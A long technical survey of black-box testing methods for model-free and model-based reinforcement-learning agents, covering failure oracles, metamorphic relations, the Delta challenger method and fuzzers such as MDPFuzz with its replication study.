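# Black-Box Testing of Model-Free and Model-Based Reinforcement-Learning Agents in Discrete and Continuous Domains

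## What the agents are and what black-box testing means

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its environment changes and it receives a reward, which is a number that scores that step. Developers have used the technique for board games, robot control and simulated driving. Black-box testing is one way to find out where a trained agent fails. The tester sets up a situation, lets the agent act in it and observes the result, without looking at the agent's parameters or internal computations. For example, a tester might lay out a track for a driving agent, start the car and note whether it hits a wall.

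Because a black-box test needs only a situation and a result, the same test can in principle be used on agents that are built very differently. Some agents choose each action directly from what they observe, while others first look ahead using a model of the environment, as a chess program does. But researchers have tried most published test methods only on model-free agents, so whether the two groups fail differently is much less settled than the number of testing papers might suggest.

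### The decision problem

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines this process by six parts: a set of states S; a set of actions A; a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action a in state s; a reward function R; a distribution over start states; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards. At each time step t, the agent observes the state s_t and picks an action a_t, and the environment returns the next state and a reward r_t. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

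A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one run from a start state to an end state, and its return is the discounted sum of rewards r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by estimating the action value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

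For example, in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a standard toy problem from an open-source collection of training environments, a car starts in a valley and must reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. The state is the car's position (−1.2 to 0.6) and velocity (−0.07 to 0.07). The documentation of OCaml's *package fehu*, a port of the same environment, lists three actions (push left, coast, push right), a reward of −1 per step, a start at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, and an end when the car reaches 0.5 or has used up 200 steps. The physics is deterministic, so only the start varies. Without discounting, a policy that reaches the top in 120 steps earns −120, and one that never gets there earns −200. A black-box test of this agent starts the car at one position, say −0.47, and checks whether it reaches the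 top within 200 steps.

### Agents with and without a model

What counts as a model needs some care, since every agent learns something about its environment. Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to the dynamics. An agent with a model can ask what would follow from any action in any state, then go back and ask about a different action. An agent without one has to carry on from wherever its last action landed it. Model-free agents learn a policy or action values from that one-way experience alone. Four algorithms for training them recur in the testing literature:

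- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the value of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, which requires a finite list of actions.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy network directly towards higher return and limits how far each update can move it.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy network alongside a value network, with a bonus for keeping the actions varied.
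- TQC (truncated quantile critics) extends SAC with several networks that predict the whole spread of possible returns, and drops the highest predictions to curb over-optimism.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares test methods on three model-free agents: a DQN agent in Mountain Car, a TQC agent that controls a two-legged robot in BipedalWalker, and a PPO agent that drives in the simulator CARLA.

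Model-based agents differ in where their model comes from and when they use it. AlphaGo Zero is given its model, the rules of Go. Before each move it runs a tree search through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, and picks its move from the result. Moerland and colleagues estimate that it plans with roughly 320,000 steps in the model per move. The network can misjudge a position and the search can overlook a reply, but the model always gives the correct result of a move.

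That guarantee disappears when the agent plans each action with a model it has learned. MuZero does this in board games. TD-MPC2 does it in continuous control, where Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) trained it on 104 tasks. At each step, TD-MPC2 compresses the observation into an internal vector, samples many short sequences of actions, and simulates each sequence in the learned model. It scores a sequence by adding the rewards the model predicts to a learned estimate of the rewards beyond the planning horizon. It then shifts its sampling towards the better sequences, repeats this a fixed number of times, and executes only the first action. Because TD-MPC2 uses the model's predictions to choose each action, a wrong prediction can lead directly to a wrong action.

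Other agents use a learned model only in training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which learns a world model that predicts future internal representations, rewards and whether the episode continues. Its policy network, the actor, learns from trajectories of up to 16 steps that the world model generates. In the real environment, however, the actor picks actions "without lookahead planning". Hansen and colleagues therefore describe DreamerV3 as a method that uses a model to optimise a model-free policy.

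To a black-box tester, a deployed DreamerV3 agent is thus an ordinary policy network that takes in observations and outputs actions without any search. Its actions can still depend on earlier events in the episode, because the actor reads the world model's running internal state, and the parts of the model that encode observations and carry information forward serve as a memory. A model-free agent with a recurrent network has the same property, and the tester cannot tell the two apart from behaviour alone. Errors in the world model may well have shaped the policy during training, but the deployed agent does not consult the model's forecasts before it acts.

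For testing, the label "model-based" matters less than whether the agent plans at decision time. Moerland and colleagues don't count a planner as reinforcement learning if it is given its model and learns no policy or value function, but a tester can treat it like any other agent. The test method AIProbe, for example, has been run on a planner as well as on learned policies.

### Three spaces that are easy to confuse

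A test involves three spaces. The configuration space contains everything the tester can set before an episode begins. The state or observation space contains what the agent can receive at each step. Strictly, the state is the full situation, and the observation is the part that reaches the agent. The action space contains what the agent can do.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the configuration from the agent's observation in two simulated tasks. In the driving task, the configuration is a track, described by 12 numbers that give the location and curvature of its waypoints. The agent never receives those numbers, only 15 others at every step that summarise its position, its velocity and the stretch of track around it. In the humanoid task, where a simulated body has to stay upright, the configuration is a starting pose and the observation is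 67 numbers.

The literature does not always distinguish the test settings from the agent's state. Kang and colleagues call the 15 numbers that configure BipedalWalker a "state vector", although these numbers contain information about the terrain and the tester sets them once, before the robot moves. Their CARLA configuration has 66 numbers, which cover the route, the weather and the other vehicles. The test methods could change 63 of them. Mountain Car probably contributes to the confusion, because its start position is both the tester's setting and half of the agent's first observation.

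Most adversarial attacks on these agents distort the states that the agent perceives while it acts. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) objects that this produces states the environment would never contain. A black-box tester who changes the configuration instead alters the environment itself, without distorting what the agent perceives.

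Each of the three spaces can be discrete or continuous, independently of the others:

| Task | Configuration | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | start position and velocity, continuous | 2 continuous numbers | 3 discrete choices |
| Mountain Car Continuous | start position and velocity, continuous | 2 continuous numbers | 1 continuous number |
| Humanoid standing | starting pose, continuous | 67 continuous numbers | 21 continuous numbers |
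| Go | starting position on the board, discrete | board position, discrete | legal moves, discrete |

A DQN agent in Mountain Car therefore has continuous states and discrete actions. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* has the same two observations but replaces the three discrete actions with a single number between −1 and 1. A claim that a test method "handles continuous domains" is ambiguous unless we know which of the three spaces was continuous.

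Uesato and colleagues also express the test in compact notation. Let x be the configuration, and let Z be all the randomness, in the agent or the environment, that the tester neither controls nor sees. The outcome c(x, Z) is 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise. If the tester draws configurations from a distribution P_X, the agent's failure rate is p = E[c(X, Z)], the average outcome over X and Z. So p depends on both the agent and P_X. If the tester draws tracks with sharper bends, for example, the failure rate can rise without any change in the agent.

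### How much the tester may look at

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, state the usual black-box assumption that the tester has no access to the agent's internal states or parameters and records only the state, action, reward and next state at each step. They note that this suits proprietary agents and third-party services. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access, for AI systems in general, as full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access is partial access between these two.

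Zolfagharian and colleagues use the term data-box testing for cases where the tester has the agent's training data but not its internals. Their own method, STARLA, needs slightly more. To reduce the number of distinct states, it reads the agent's action values, rounds them into buckets, and treats two states as the same when their rounded values match for every action. Someone observing the agent's behaviour would see only the action it took, not these values. It seems fair to use "data-box" for access to either training logs or action values. The method of Uesato and colleagues is similar, since it predicts failures from a record of the episodes in which the agent failed during training.

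These requirements affect which agents a method can test. A DQN agent computes a value for every action because it chooses actions by comparing those values. A PPO agent has no such values, and a tree search keeps other statistics. When a planning agent makes a bad move, a tester outside the agent cannot tell whether the cause was a false prediction or a poor search. White-box access would let the tester distinguish the two by exposing the predictions the agent acted on.

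Many test methods also assume that the agent is deterministic. Zolfagharian and colleagues assume this only of the agent, while He and colleagues assume it of both the agent and the environment. TD-MPC2 finds its plans by random sampling, and DreamerV3 samples its actions from the actor's probabilities, so either agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next from the same configuration.

Testers need an environment they can adjust, however much access they have to the agent. The original Atari emulators, a popular testbed for years, gave testers no practical way to view or edit a game's state, so *ToyBox* (2018) supplied adjustable versions of the games.

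### Why average reward is not enough

Researchers normally report an agent's average return, but failures can have almost no visible effect on that figure. Suppose a Mountain Car agent reaches the top in 110 steps from 98.9% of starting positions and runs out of time from the other 1.1%. Its average return is 0.989 × (−110) + 0.011 × (−200), or about −111. A second agent that never fails but always needs 111 steps has the same average. Worse behavior can also earn more reward. In an example from Zolfagharian and colleagues, a driverless car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner and may earn more reward as a result.

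Counting failures directly is better, but random testing needs many episodes when failures are rare. If each randomly drawn configuration leads to failure with probability p, independently of the others, then n episodes all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester must bring that probability down to 0.05, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

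episodes, or roughly 3/p when p is small. Kang and colleagues estimated failure rates from 1,000 random configurations per agent and got 1.1% for DQN in Mountain Car, 1.6% for TQC in BipedalWalker and 7.2% for PPO in CARLA. The formula then asks for 271, 186 and 41 episodes. At p = 0.01% it asks for about 30,000.

Agents can be more reliable than that. The median humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues tested fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 510,000 episodes. Because random testing takes so long, testers have a reason to steer their tests, for instance by fuzzing, which repeatedly alters earlier tests and keeps the promising ones.

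Random testing also makes it hard to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid agent from successive points in training and tested them at random. Thirty-six never failed, so the test could not rank those versions, even though their true failure rates differed. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, although average return usually does, and taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

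Modest test budgets also make failure-rate estimates imprecise. Eleven failures in 1,000 episodes (1.1%) are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 2%. Even 1,000 random episodes without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

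## Running a test and deciding whether the agent failed

A single black-box test has six steps:

1. Choose a configuration, such as a start position or a layout of obstacles, and check that the environment allows it.
2. Reset the environment to that configuration and clear whatever the agent remembers from the last episode.
3. Let the agent act until the environment ends the episode or the step limit runs out.
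4. Record the trace: the state, action, reward and next state at every step, and the reason the episode ended.
5. Apply the oracle, which is the rule by which the tester decides whether the episode counts as a failure.
6. If the outcome is random, repeat the run from the same configuration.

If an agent has memory, such as the internal state of a recurrent network, the tester needs to clear it before each episode. Otherwise the result of a test depends on which test came before it. The reason an episode ended also matters, because the same ending can be a success in one environment and a failure in another. Reaching the step limit is a success in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps, but a failure in Mountain Car.

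### What has to stay fixed

To reproduce a failure, the tester needs the same agent parameters, environment version, configuration, step limit and random seeds. A seed initializes a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed. The tester should also record whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the most probable one, since the same network gives a different policy under each setting. Giving the agent and the environment separate generators also helps. If they share one, a single extra draw by the agent changes the environment's random events, such as wind or traffic, for the rest of the episode.

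For an agent that plans at decision time, this list also includes the search budget. A tree search with two seconds per move runs more simulations on an idle computer than on a busy one, so it may choose a different move. Limiting the search by simulations instead of seconds removes this dependence. But if the deployed agent has a time limit, a fixed count tests a slightly different agent, so the tester should log how many simulations each move used and try the range of counts that the deployed agent would reach.

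The search also has its own seed, which in TD-MPC2 determines the action sequences that the agent considers. When several processors share one tree search, fixing the seed and the count may not make the search repeatable, because the order in which the processors finish affects which branches the search explores next.

A world model's hidden state makes it harder to start a test partway through an episode. Suppose a DreamerV3 agent crashes at step 400 and the tester wants to retry from step 380. Restoring the environment to step 380 doesn't restore the agent's hidden state, which summarizes the earlier steps. The tester could save and reload that state, but it is internal to the agent, so a strictly black-box tester has to replay the episode from the start with the same seeds. Recurrent model-free agents have the same problem, as do planners that start each search from the plan or tree left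 over from the previous move.

Fixed seeds make a failure reproducible, but they don't show how often it happens, because every run with the same seed gives the same result. To measure the failure rate, the tester varies the seeds and logs each one. If the agent fails in 30% of runs from some configuration, the tester has a 70% chance of missing the failure with one run but only a 2.8% chance with ten independent runs (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). If the agent fails in only 5% of runs, the chance of missing the failure in ten runs is 60%, and the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

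Whether to repeat a configuration depends on the aim. A tester with 1,000 episodes who wants the failure rate over a whole distribution gets the best estimate by running 1,000 different configurations once each, because repeating a configuration gives less information about that rate than running a new one. Judging a particular configuration or checking a repair requires repeats. If a developer's repair did nothing, the configuration with the 30% failure rate would still pass a single retest 70% of the time.

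### Crashes, broken limits and reward thresholds

The simplest oracle is a condition the tester can check on the trace. He and colleagues count a CartPole episode as a failure if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Hopper and Walker2D, where a one-legged and a two-legged simulated robot, respectively, learn to move forward, a failure is a fall or a joint beyond its limits. Such an oracle requires no second agent or knowledge of the best behaviour. However, it misses agents that waste energy or nearly crash but stay within the limits, and it counts unavoidable crashes as failures.

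Where a task has no obvious crash, the tester can set a minimum reward instead. He et al. do this for Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height and loses one point per step, for at most 500 steps. An episode fails if its total reward falls below −100. Their agent averages −81.3, fairly close to the threshold, and two hours of fuzzing found about 1,184 failures, compared with between 77 and 252 in each of the other four tasks. An agent that reaches the target in 110 steps fails by this rule, even though the episode allows 500, so the count reflects the choice of threshold as well as the quality of the agent. The same threshold also applies to every starting state, although some may need more than 100 steps even with perfect control and others are easy enough that a clumsy run can pass.

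### Bugs as avoidable bad behaviour

Researchers in automated planning, the field that studies how to compute sequences of actions from a known model, have a stricter definition that deals with both problems. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, define a bug by comparing the agent with the best possible policy from the same state. Let V^π(s) be the value that policy π achieves from state s, and V*(s) the best value that any policy could achieve from there. Then s is a bug if

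|V*(s) − V^π(s)| > 0.

In deterministic planning tasks, where the value is the cost of the plan, a bug is a state from which the policy finds no plan although one exists, or finds one that costs more than necessary. If no sequence of actions can complete the task, the task is infeasible and the agent's failure is not a bug. A failure on a task the agent could have completed is an agent error. The planning definition of a bug is broader than agent error because it also includes completing the task inefficiently.

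V*(s) is hard to find. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* that if optimal planning were feasible in a domain, nobody would need to learn a policy for it. Practical oracles therefore confirm only some of the bugs. Any plan better than the agent's proves that a state is a bug, even if the plan isn't optimal, but a state may still be a bug if the oracle finds no better plan.

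Jain and colleagues simplify the problem by testing only for safety. They call a state safe if some policy avoids every unsafe state from there on, whatever the random outcomes. A safe state is a bug if the agent's policy can lead from it to an unsafe one. In their driving example, accelerating towards a wall is a bug, but being hit by an object the car can't avoid is not. To confirm a bug, they search for a safe alternative policy. One version of the search may depart from the agent's choices only once per run, so if it succeeds, changing a single decision would have kept the agent safe. They report that these searches are often fast and that safety testing can take fairly little computation, unlike testing for optimal cost.

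Under their definition, if the car accelerates towards a wall, every earlier state in that run is also a bug, even the one where the car turned a corner 27 steps before. Jain and colleagues therefore define a fault as a single decision that takes the agent from a safe state to one that may be unsafe. Faults are more useful to a developer but harder to establish, because the tester has to prove that no safe policy exists after the bad decision.

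These searches need a model of the environment from which the tester can list the possible next states. They don't need the agent's parameters, but they assume that its policy depends only on the current state. An agent with memory can act differently in the same state depending on what came before, so the tester would have to include the history in the state.

### Making the task easier

Metamorphic testing avoids the search for a better policy by comparing the agent's behaviour on two related tasks. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a testing tool for reinforcement learning, gives the general form. For a program P and any two inputs x and y, a metamorphic relation is a rule

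r_i(x, y) ⟹ r_o(P(x), P(y)),

so if the inputs are related in one specified way, the outputs must be related in another. A violation proves that the program is incorrect. A program that satisfies the relation may still be wrong.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, built such a relation for trained agents. A state s′ relaxes a state s if s′ is easier, meaning any solution for s also works for s′. For example, s′ might be the same scene with an obstacle moved out of the way. The tester runs the agent from both states. If it succeeds from s and fails from s′, s′ is a bug, because the actions that worked from s would have worked there too. They used this method on three single-agent games and found true bugs, meaning failures the agent could have avoided.

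The tester has to know that the change makes the task easier. If a robot relies on a wall to stop itself, removing the wall makes its task harder. The oracle also misses any bug where the agent fails on both versions, which is likely for an agent that is bad at the task in general. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) note that the earlier relaxations were designed by hand, and show how to derive such relations automatically in deterministic planning. Their oracles found bugs much faster than search-based ones, and combining the two kinds was almost always best.

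In 2025 Eniser, Lin and colleagues extended the idea from crashes to reward and random outcomes in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*. The expected reward from s′ should be at least as high as from s. Since they can't compute the expectation, they run the agent N times from each state, pair up the runs, and report a bug only if s′ gives the lower reward in all N pairs. If the two states are equally hard and no rewards tie, s′ will give the lower reward in all of five pairs by chance 1 time in 32, which would produce about 31 false reports among 1,000 such pairs of states. A larger N removes most of these but misses more real bugs. If the agent does worse from s′ in 90% of paired runs, the test finds the bug 59% of the time with five pairs and only 35% with ten.

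Other relations concern how efficiently or consistently an agent acts. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) lists four relations for agents that plan household-style tasks. For instance, if an agent has a 20-step plan, replacing the fourth action with an irrelevant one and replanning from there should not give a plan shorter than 20 steps. Changing the lighting or materials should not shorten the plan either. A shorter plan in either case shows that the original was not optimal. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applies five relations to robots that act on camera images and written instructions, and recommends using them alongside checks on whether the robot completed its task. The relations can reveal unsafe or inconsistent movement in a run that reaches its goal, but testers still have to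 tune the thresholds by hand.

### Delta: a second policy from the agent's own test runs

A tester can also prove that an agent did badly by producing another policy that does better from the same start. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors* (2025) uses a search-based planner as the other policy. Training a second agent from scratch takes substantial resources, so He and colleagues train one from data the tester already has. Their method, Delta, first runs CureFuzz, a black-box fuzzer, for two hours of ordinary safety testing and keeps every trace.

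Delta then trains a second agent, the challenger, on those traces alone, without any further contact with the environment. This is offline reinforcement learning. He and colleagues tried three algorithms:

- BC (behaviour cloning) copies the actions in the data.
- BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) learns action values but only considers actions similar to those in the data.
- CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers its value estimates for actions that the data rarely contain.

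The challenger can beat the agent whose behaviour it was trained on because the traces include failures as well as successes and start from many places. It can learn to join good parts of different runs into a route that the original agent never took as a whole.

In the last stage, Delta runs both agents from the same initial state and reports a flaw if

R(challenger) > R(agent) + δ,

where R is the total reward of the run. He and colleagues set δ = 0 throughout, so any advantage counts. To find promising starts, Delta keeps a collection of earlier ones, picks one, alters it slightly and runs both agents from the result. The probability of picking a start σ is proportional to

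E(σ) = αD(σ) + βA(σ) + λ(1 − I(σ)).

D measures how unfamiliar the agent's states are. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to imitate its outputs on the states seen so far, so the second network's error is large on unfamiliar states. A is the exponential of the challenger's reward minus the agent's. I is the share of the regions visited by the agent that the challenger also visited, so 1 − I is high when the two behave differently. α, β and λ are weighting constants. The exponential makes A extremely sensitive to the scale of the reward. Hopper returns are around 3,000, and a lead of 50 points already gives e^50, about 5 × 10^21. Unless the implementation rescales the rewards, testing will focus almost entirely on the start where the challenger's lead is largest.

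BCQ challengers exposed the most flaws in all five tasks. These are the average results over five runs of two hours each:

| Task | Agent's mean reward | BCQ challenger's mean reward | Starts reported | Distinct regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 81 |
| Mountain Car | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 1,739 | 1,649 |
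| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 1,543 | 1,508 |

The test reports an average of 2,518 starts per task. In a deterministic setting each report is sound, since the challenger's run proves that more reward was available. In Acrobot the challenger is slightly worse than the agent on average, yet this task has the most reports. Any two different policies of similar quality will each beat the other from some starts, and with δ = 0 a lead of a single step is enough for a report. The count therefore shows how many starts leave room for improvement, however small, but it is a poor measure of the agent's overall quality.

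Many reports also describe the same flaw. He and colleagues divided the possible starting states into a grid, and the 3,752 Mountain Car reports fall into 58 of its cells. When they grouped the agent's trajectories by similarity, they found only three or four patterns of behaviour in that task.

They also gave the same BCQ challengers to three fuzzers built to find crashes. Delta reported 50.2% more flaws on average than the best of the three in each task. Some advantage was to be expected, since only Delta steers towards starts where the challenger is ahead. When He and colleagues removed the part of the formula that does this, the number of flaws reported in Acrobot fell from 5,450 to 2,238.

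More persuasive evidence comes from repair. He and colleagues used CQL to train the original agent further on every run that the challenger had won. Mean reward rose in all five tasks, by about 12% in Walker2D. They then retested the repaired agents on the starts that had caused safety failures. Failures fell from 167 to none in Mountain Car and from 154 to 40 in Hopper. A fresh search with CureFuzz still found 37 failures in Mountain Car and 106 in Hopper. The repair worked better on known failures than on new ones, so a repaired agent needs a new search as well as a retest. He and colleagues compared each agent only with its version before the repair, and extra CQL training on ordinary runs might have produced some of the same gain.

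Delta can miss flaws as well. If safety testing neglected part of the environment, the challenger will be weak there and won't expose the agent's mistakes. The method also defines good behaviour by the reward function, so in the earlier example of a car that earns more reward by ignoring stop signs, a reckless challenger would make a careful driver look flawed.

Delta's comparison depends on the agent and environment being deterministic. Suppose the challenger is an exact copy of an agent that samples its actions. One run of each from the same start usually gives two different rewards, and the copy gets the higher one about half the time. Delta would report flaws at about half of all starts.

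The assumption excludes PPO and SAC agents that sample their actions, DreamerV3 as its developers run it, and TD-MPC2, which samples its plans randomly. It also excludes tree search with a time limit and any environment with random wind or traffic. Some of these agents have a deterministic version. A SAC agent, for example, can always take the mean of its action distribution. A tester can fix a planner's seed, but the verdict then applies only to that seed. A tree search with a fixed number of simulations, a single processor and no random choices would meet the assumption without changes. Delta needs only traces, so nothing else in it rules out planners. However, He and colleagues tested it only on two model-free agents, SAC and double DQN.

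For random environments, they propose a statistical version that runs each agent five times from the same start. It reports a flaw if a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the two sets of rewards, gives a p-value below 0.05. On Hopper with random wind, it reported 88 flaws, while the best crash fuzzer reported 32. The original test had reported 1,739 on ordinary Hopper. Each start now takes ten episodes instead of two, which accounts for a factor of about five in the drop, and the stricter test probably accounts for much of the rest. Some of the 88 may be false, because a 0.05 threshold allows false reports at up to 5% of the starts where the two agents are equally good. The same test could in principle handle agents that act randomly, but the randomness in the wind experiment was in the environment, so the results give no direct evidence about planners.

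### An oracle for the training program

A bug in the training program can produce a bad agent. *Design and Evaluation of Test Oracles for Control-CPS and Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, 2026) describes an oracle for testing such programs. It uses control problems with known good solutions. Zhang and four co-authors first published the oracle at the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2025.

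Take a system whose state X changes according to X(t+1) = AX(t) + BU(t), where U is the control action and A and B are fixed matrices. Suppose a controller U = −KX always brings the system back to rest. Control theory then supplies a matrix P, the solution of

(A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK) − P + Q = 0

for a chosen positive-definite matrix Q, such that the quantity V(X) = XᵀPX falls at every step under that controller. V is a Lyapunov function and behaves like stored energy, which drains away as the system settles.

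Zhang generates 20 such systems and turns each into a training environment that gives more reward when V is low. The program under test trains one agent per system, without being given K. Zhang then places each agent in 800 random states and checks whether its action lowers V. An agent passes if V falls in at least a share ϑ of the states, and the program passes if at least a share θ of its 20 agents pass. The tester doesn't need access to source code but must be able to run the training program many times. All the test runs took up to 129 hours on a laptop.

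The benchmark had 112 versions of three standard model-free algorithms, PPO, A2C and TD3. Half contained bugs, nearly all planted. With ϑ = 95% and θ = 75%, the oracle caught 34 of the 56 buggy versions and raised no false alarms. With ϑ = 100% and the same θ, it caught 45 but flagged every version of TD3, including all 15 sound ones. Under the strict setting, an agent that handles 799 states out of 800 still fails. A controller can also let this particular V rise briefly while bringing a system to rest.

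The oracle raised no false alarms on the 56 sound programs at ϑ = 95%, but Zhang made all 56 from three original programs by adding instructions that have no effect, so this is in effect evidence from only three programs. Zhang also compared the settings on the same benchmark used for the results, and regards the best choice of ϑ and θ as an open problem.

Three human experts judged recordings of trained agents on two standard control tasks. They flagged 38 of the 56 buggy versions and 38 of the 56 sound ones, which is no better than chance. This was partly because a version counted as buggy if any one of its six recordings looked abnormal. Under that rule, if the experts wrongly rejected about 17% of sound recordings, with each error independent of the others, they would flag 68% of the sound versions.

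The Lyapunov oracle can't evaluate an agent already trained to drive or play a game, because it relies on agents trained in its own linear systems. The same procedure could test a program that trains agents with a world model, but all three algorithms in the benchmark were model-free.

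## Generating test cases by random sampling and mutation

The simplest way to generate tests is to draw each configuration at random, run the agent and apply the oracle. Random testing does not use the results of earlier episodes, but choosing each new test takes almost no time. Because every test comes from the same distribution, the share that fails directly estimates the agent's failure rate. This is not true of a method that steers towards failures, because the share then also depends on how well the method steers.

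Random testing can run many more tests than a guided method when episodes are short. In the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, it completed about 627,000 Mountain Car episodes in 12 hours, or 14.5 per second. A guided method that spent an extra tenth of a second on each test would complete about 256,000 in the same time, so it would need to find nearly 2.5 times as many failures per test to match random testing's total. The same delay would hardly matter in CARLA, where an episode took about 18 seconds.

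Random draws also leave gaps and clusters by chance. Latin Hypercube sampling, which AIProbe uses, reduces both by dividing each setting's range into equal slices and drawing one value from each.

### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing assumes that failures often lie close to configurations that already gave the agent trouble. If a car that starts at −0.47 only just reaches the hilltop in time, one that starts at −0.472 may not. A fuzzer therefore keeps a pool of configurations and makes new tests by altering them:

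1. Fill the pool with randomly drawn configurations, run the agent from each, and record its reward and any other scores.
2. Select a configuration from the pool, favouring those with high scores.
3. Mutate it by making a small random change, and check that the environment allows the result.
4. Run the agent from the new configuration.
5. If the agent fails, save the configuration as a failure.
6. If the agent succeeds, add the configuration to the pool if it looks promising, and otherwise discard it.
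7. Return to step 2 until the time or the test budget runs out.

In fuzzing papers, "seeds" are the configurations in the initial pool, not the seeds of random number generators. A "crash" is any failure, including a car running out of time.

Fuzzers differ mainly in steps 2 and 6. Most score a configuration from episodes the agent has already run, whereas a surrogate predicts the outcome in advance. Mutation depends on the task. In CARLA, *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) adds small random numbers to the vehicles' positions. In BipedalWalker, it changes the order of the obstacles and leaves flat ground between them, so that a perfect walker could always get past. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes this configuration as 15 values from 0 to 3, which stand for flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump, so there are 4^15,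 or about a billion, possible tracks. Kang and colleagues call the same 15 numbers continuous, although they are discrete in this encoding.

### MDPFuzz and its replication

MDPFuzz favours configurations where a small change has a large effect on the reward. If R(x) is the total reward from configuration x, it makes a small random change Δ, runs the agent again and computes the sensitivity

E(x) = |R(x) − R(x + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖.

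It then selects x with probability E(x) divided by the sum of E over the whole pool. The measurement requires an extra episode for each configuration that enters the pool, and it relies on the agent being deterministic. If the agent samples its actions, dividing a chance difference in reward by a very small Δ makes the configuration look extremely sensitive when it isn't.

After a mutation, MDPFuzz keeps the new configuration if it earned less reward than its parent or if the agent passed through an unusual sequence of states. To judge how unusual the sequence s_0, …, s_{M−1} is, MDPFuzz estimates its probability density as

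p(s_0) × ∏ p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t), with the product running from t = 0 to M − 2.

Each ratio estimates how likely the next state is, given the current one. A sequence counts as unusual if the result is below a threshold τ, normally 0.01. The densities come from two Gaussian mixture models, one for single states and one for pairs of neighbouring states. Each is a weighted sum of bell curves that is high where the agent has often been and low elsewhere. Pang and colleagues adjust the curves after each unusual episode instead of refitting them from scratch. In CARLA, one such calculation took 0.25 seconds, while comparing a new sequence with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds.

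The formula relies on the Markov property, so for an agent with memory, such as DreamerV3, the density would only be a rough measure of novelty.

Pang and colleagues tested five agents for 12 hours each and reported more failures with density guidance than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, came to the opposite conclusion and found serious bugs in the published code. In a multi-agent navigation task, the pool filled up with the final states of episodes instead of their starting states. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. The version without density guidance existed only for BipedalWalker, and it still spent time computing the densities without using them.

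With the bugs fixed, the version without density guidance found more failures in three of the four environments, the exception being CARLA. Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both versions from scratch and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per run. The version without density guidance found at least as many failures on every task, with 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in CARLA. Both versions ran the same number of tests, so the time spent on densities can't explain the gap. The guidance did not lead to better tests, and it more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA.

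One possible reason is that the formula multiplies many ratios, so its results tend to be extreme. Mazouni and Gotlieb noticed that most density values were close to either zero or infinity. Over 300 steps, ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 2 × 10^−14 and ratios of 1.1 to about 3 × 10^12. A small but consistent error in the fitted curves can therefore determine whether an episode counts as unusual. Raising τ from 0.01 to 1 made little difference, and none of 20 settings of the other parameters made the guidance worthwhile.

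Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, all three methods did equally well. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the agent from four million evenly spaced starts and found that its failures were clustered, which ought to favour a fuzzer. However, the failure rate was only about 0.5%, so random testing would find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests, and a modest advantage would be hard to detect.

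### Curiosity, early stopping and a grid of behaviours

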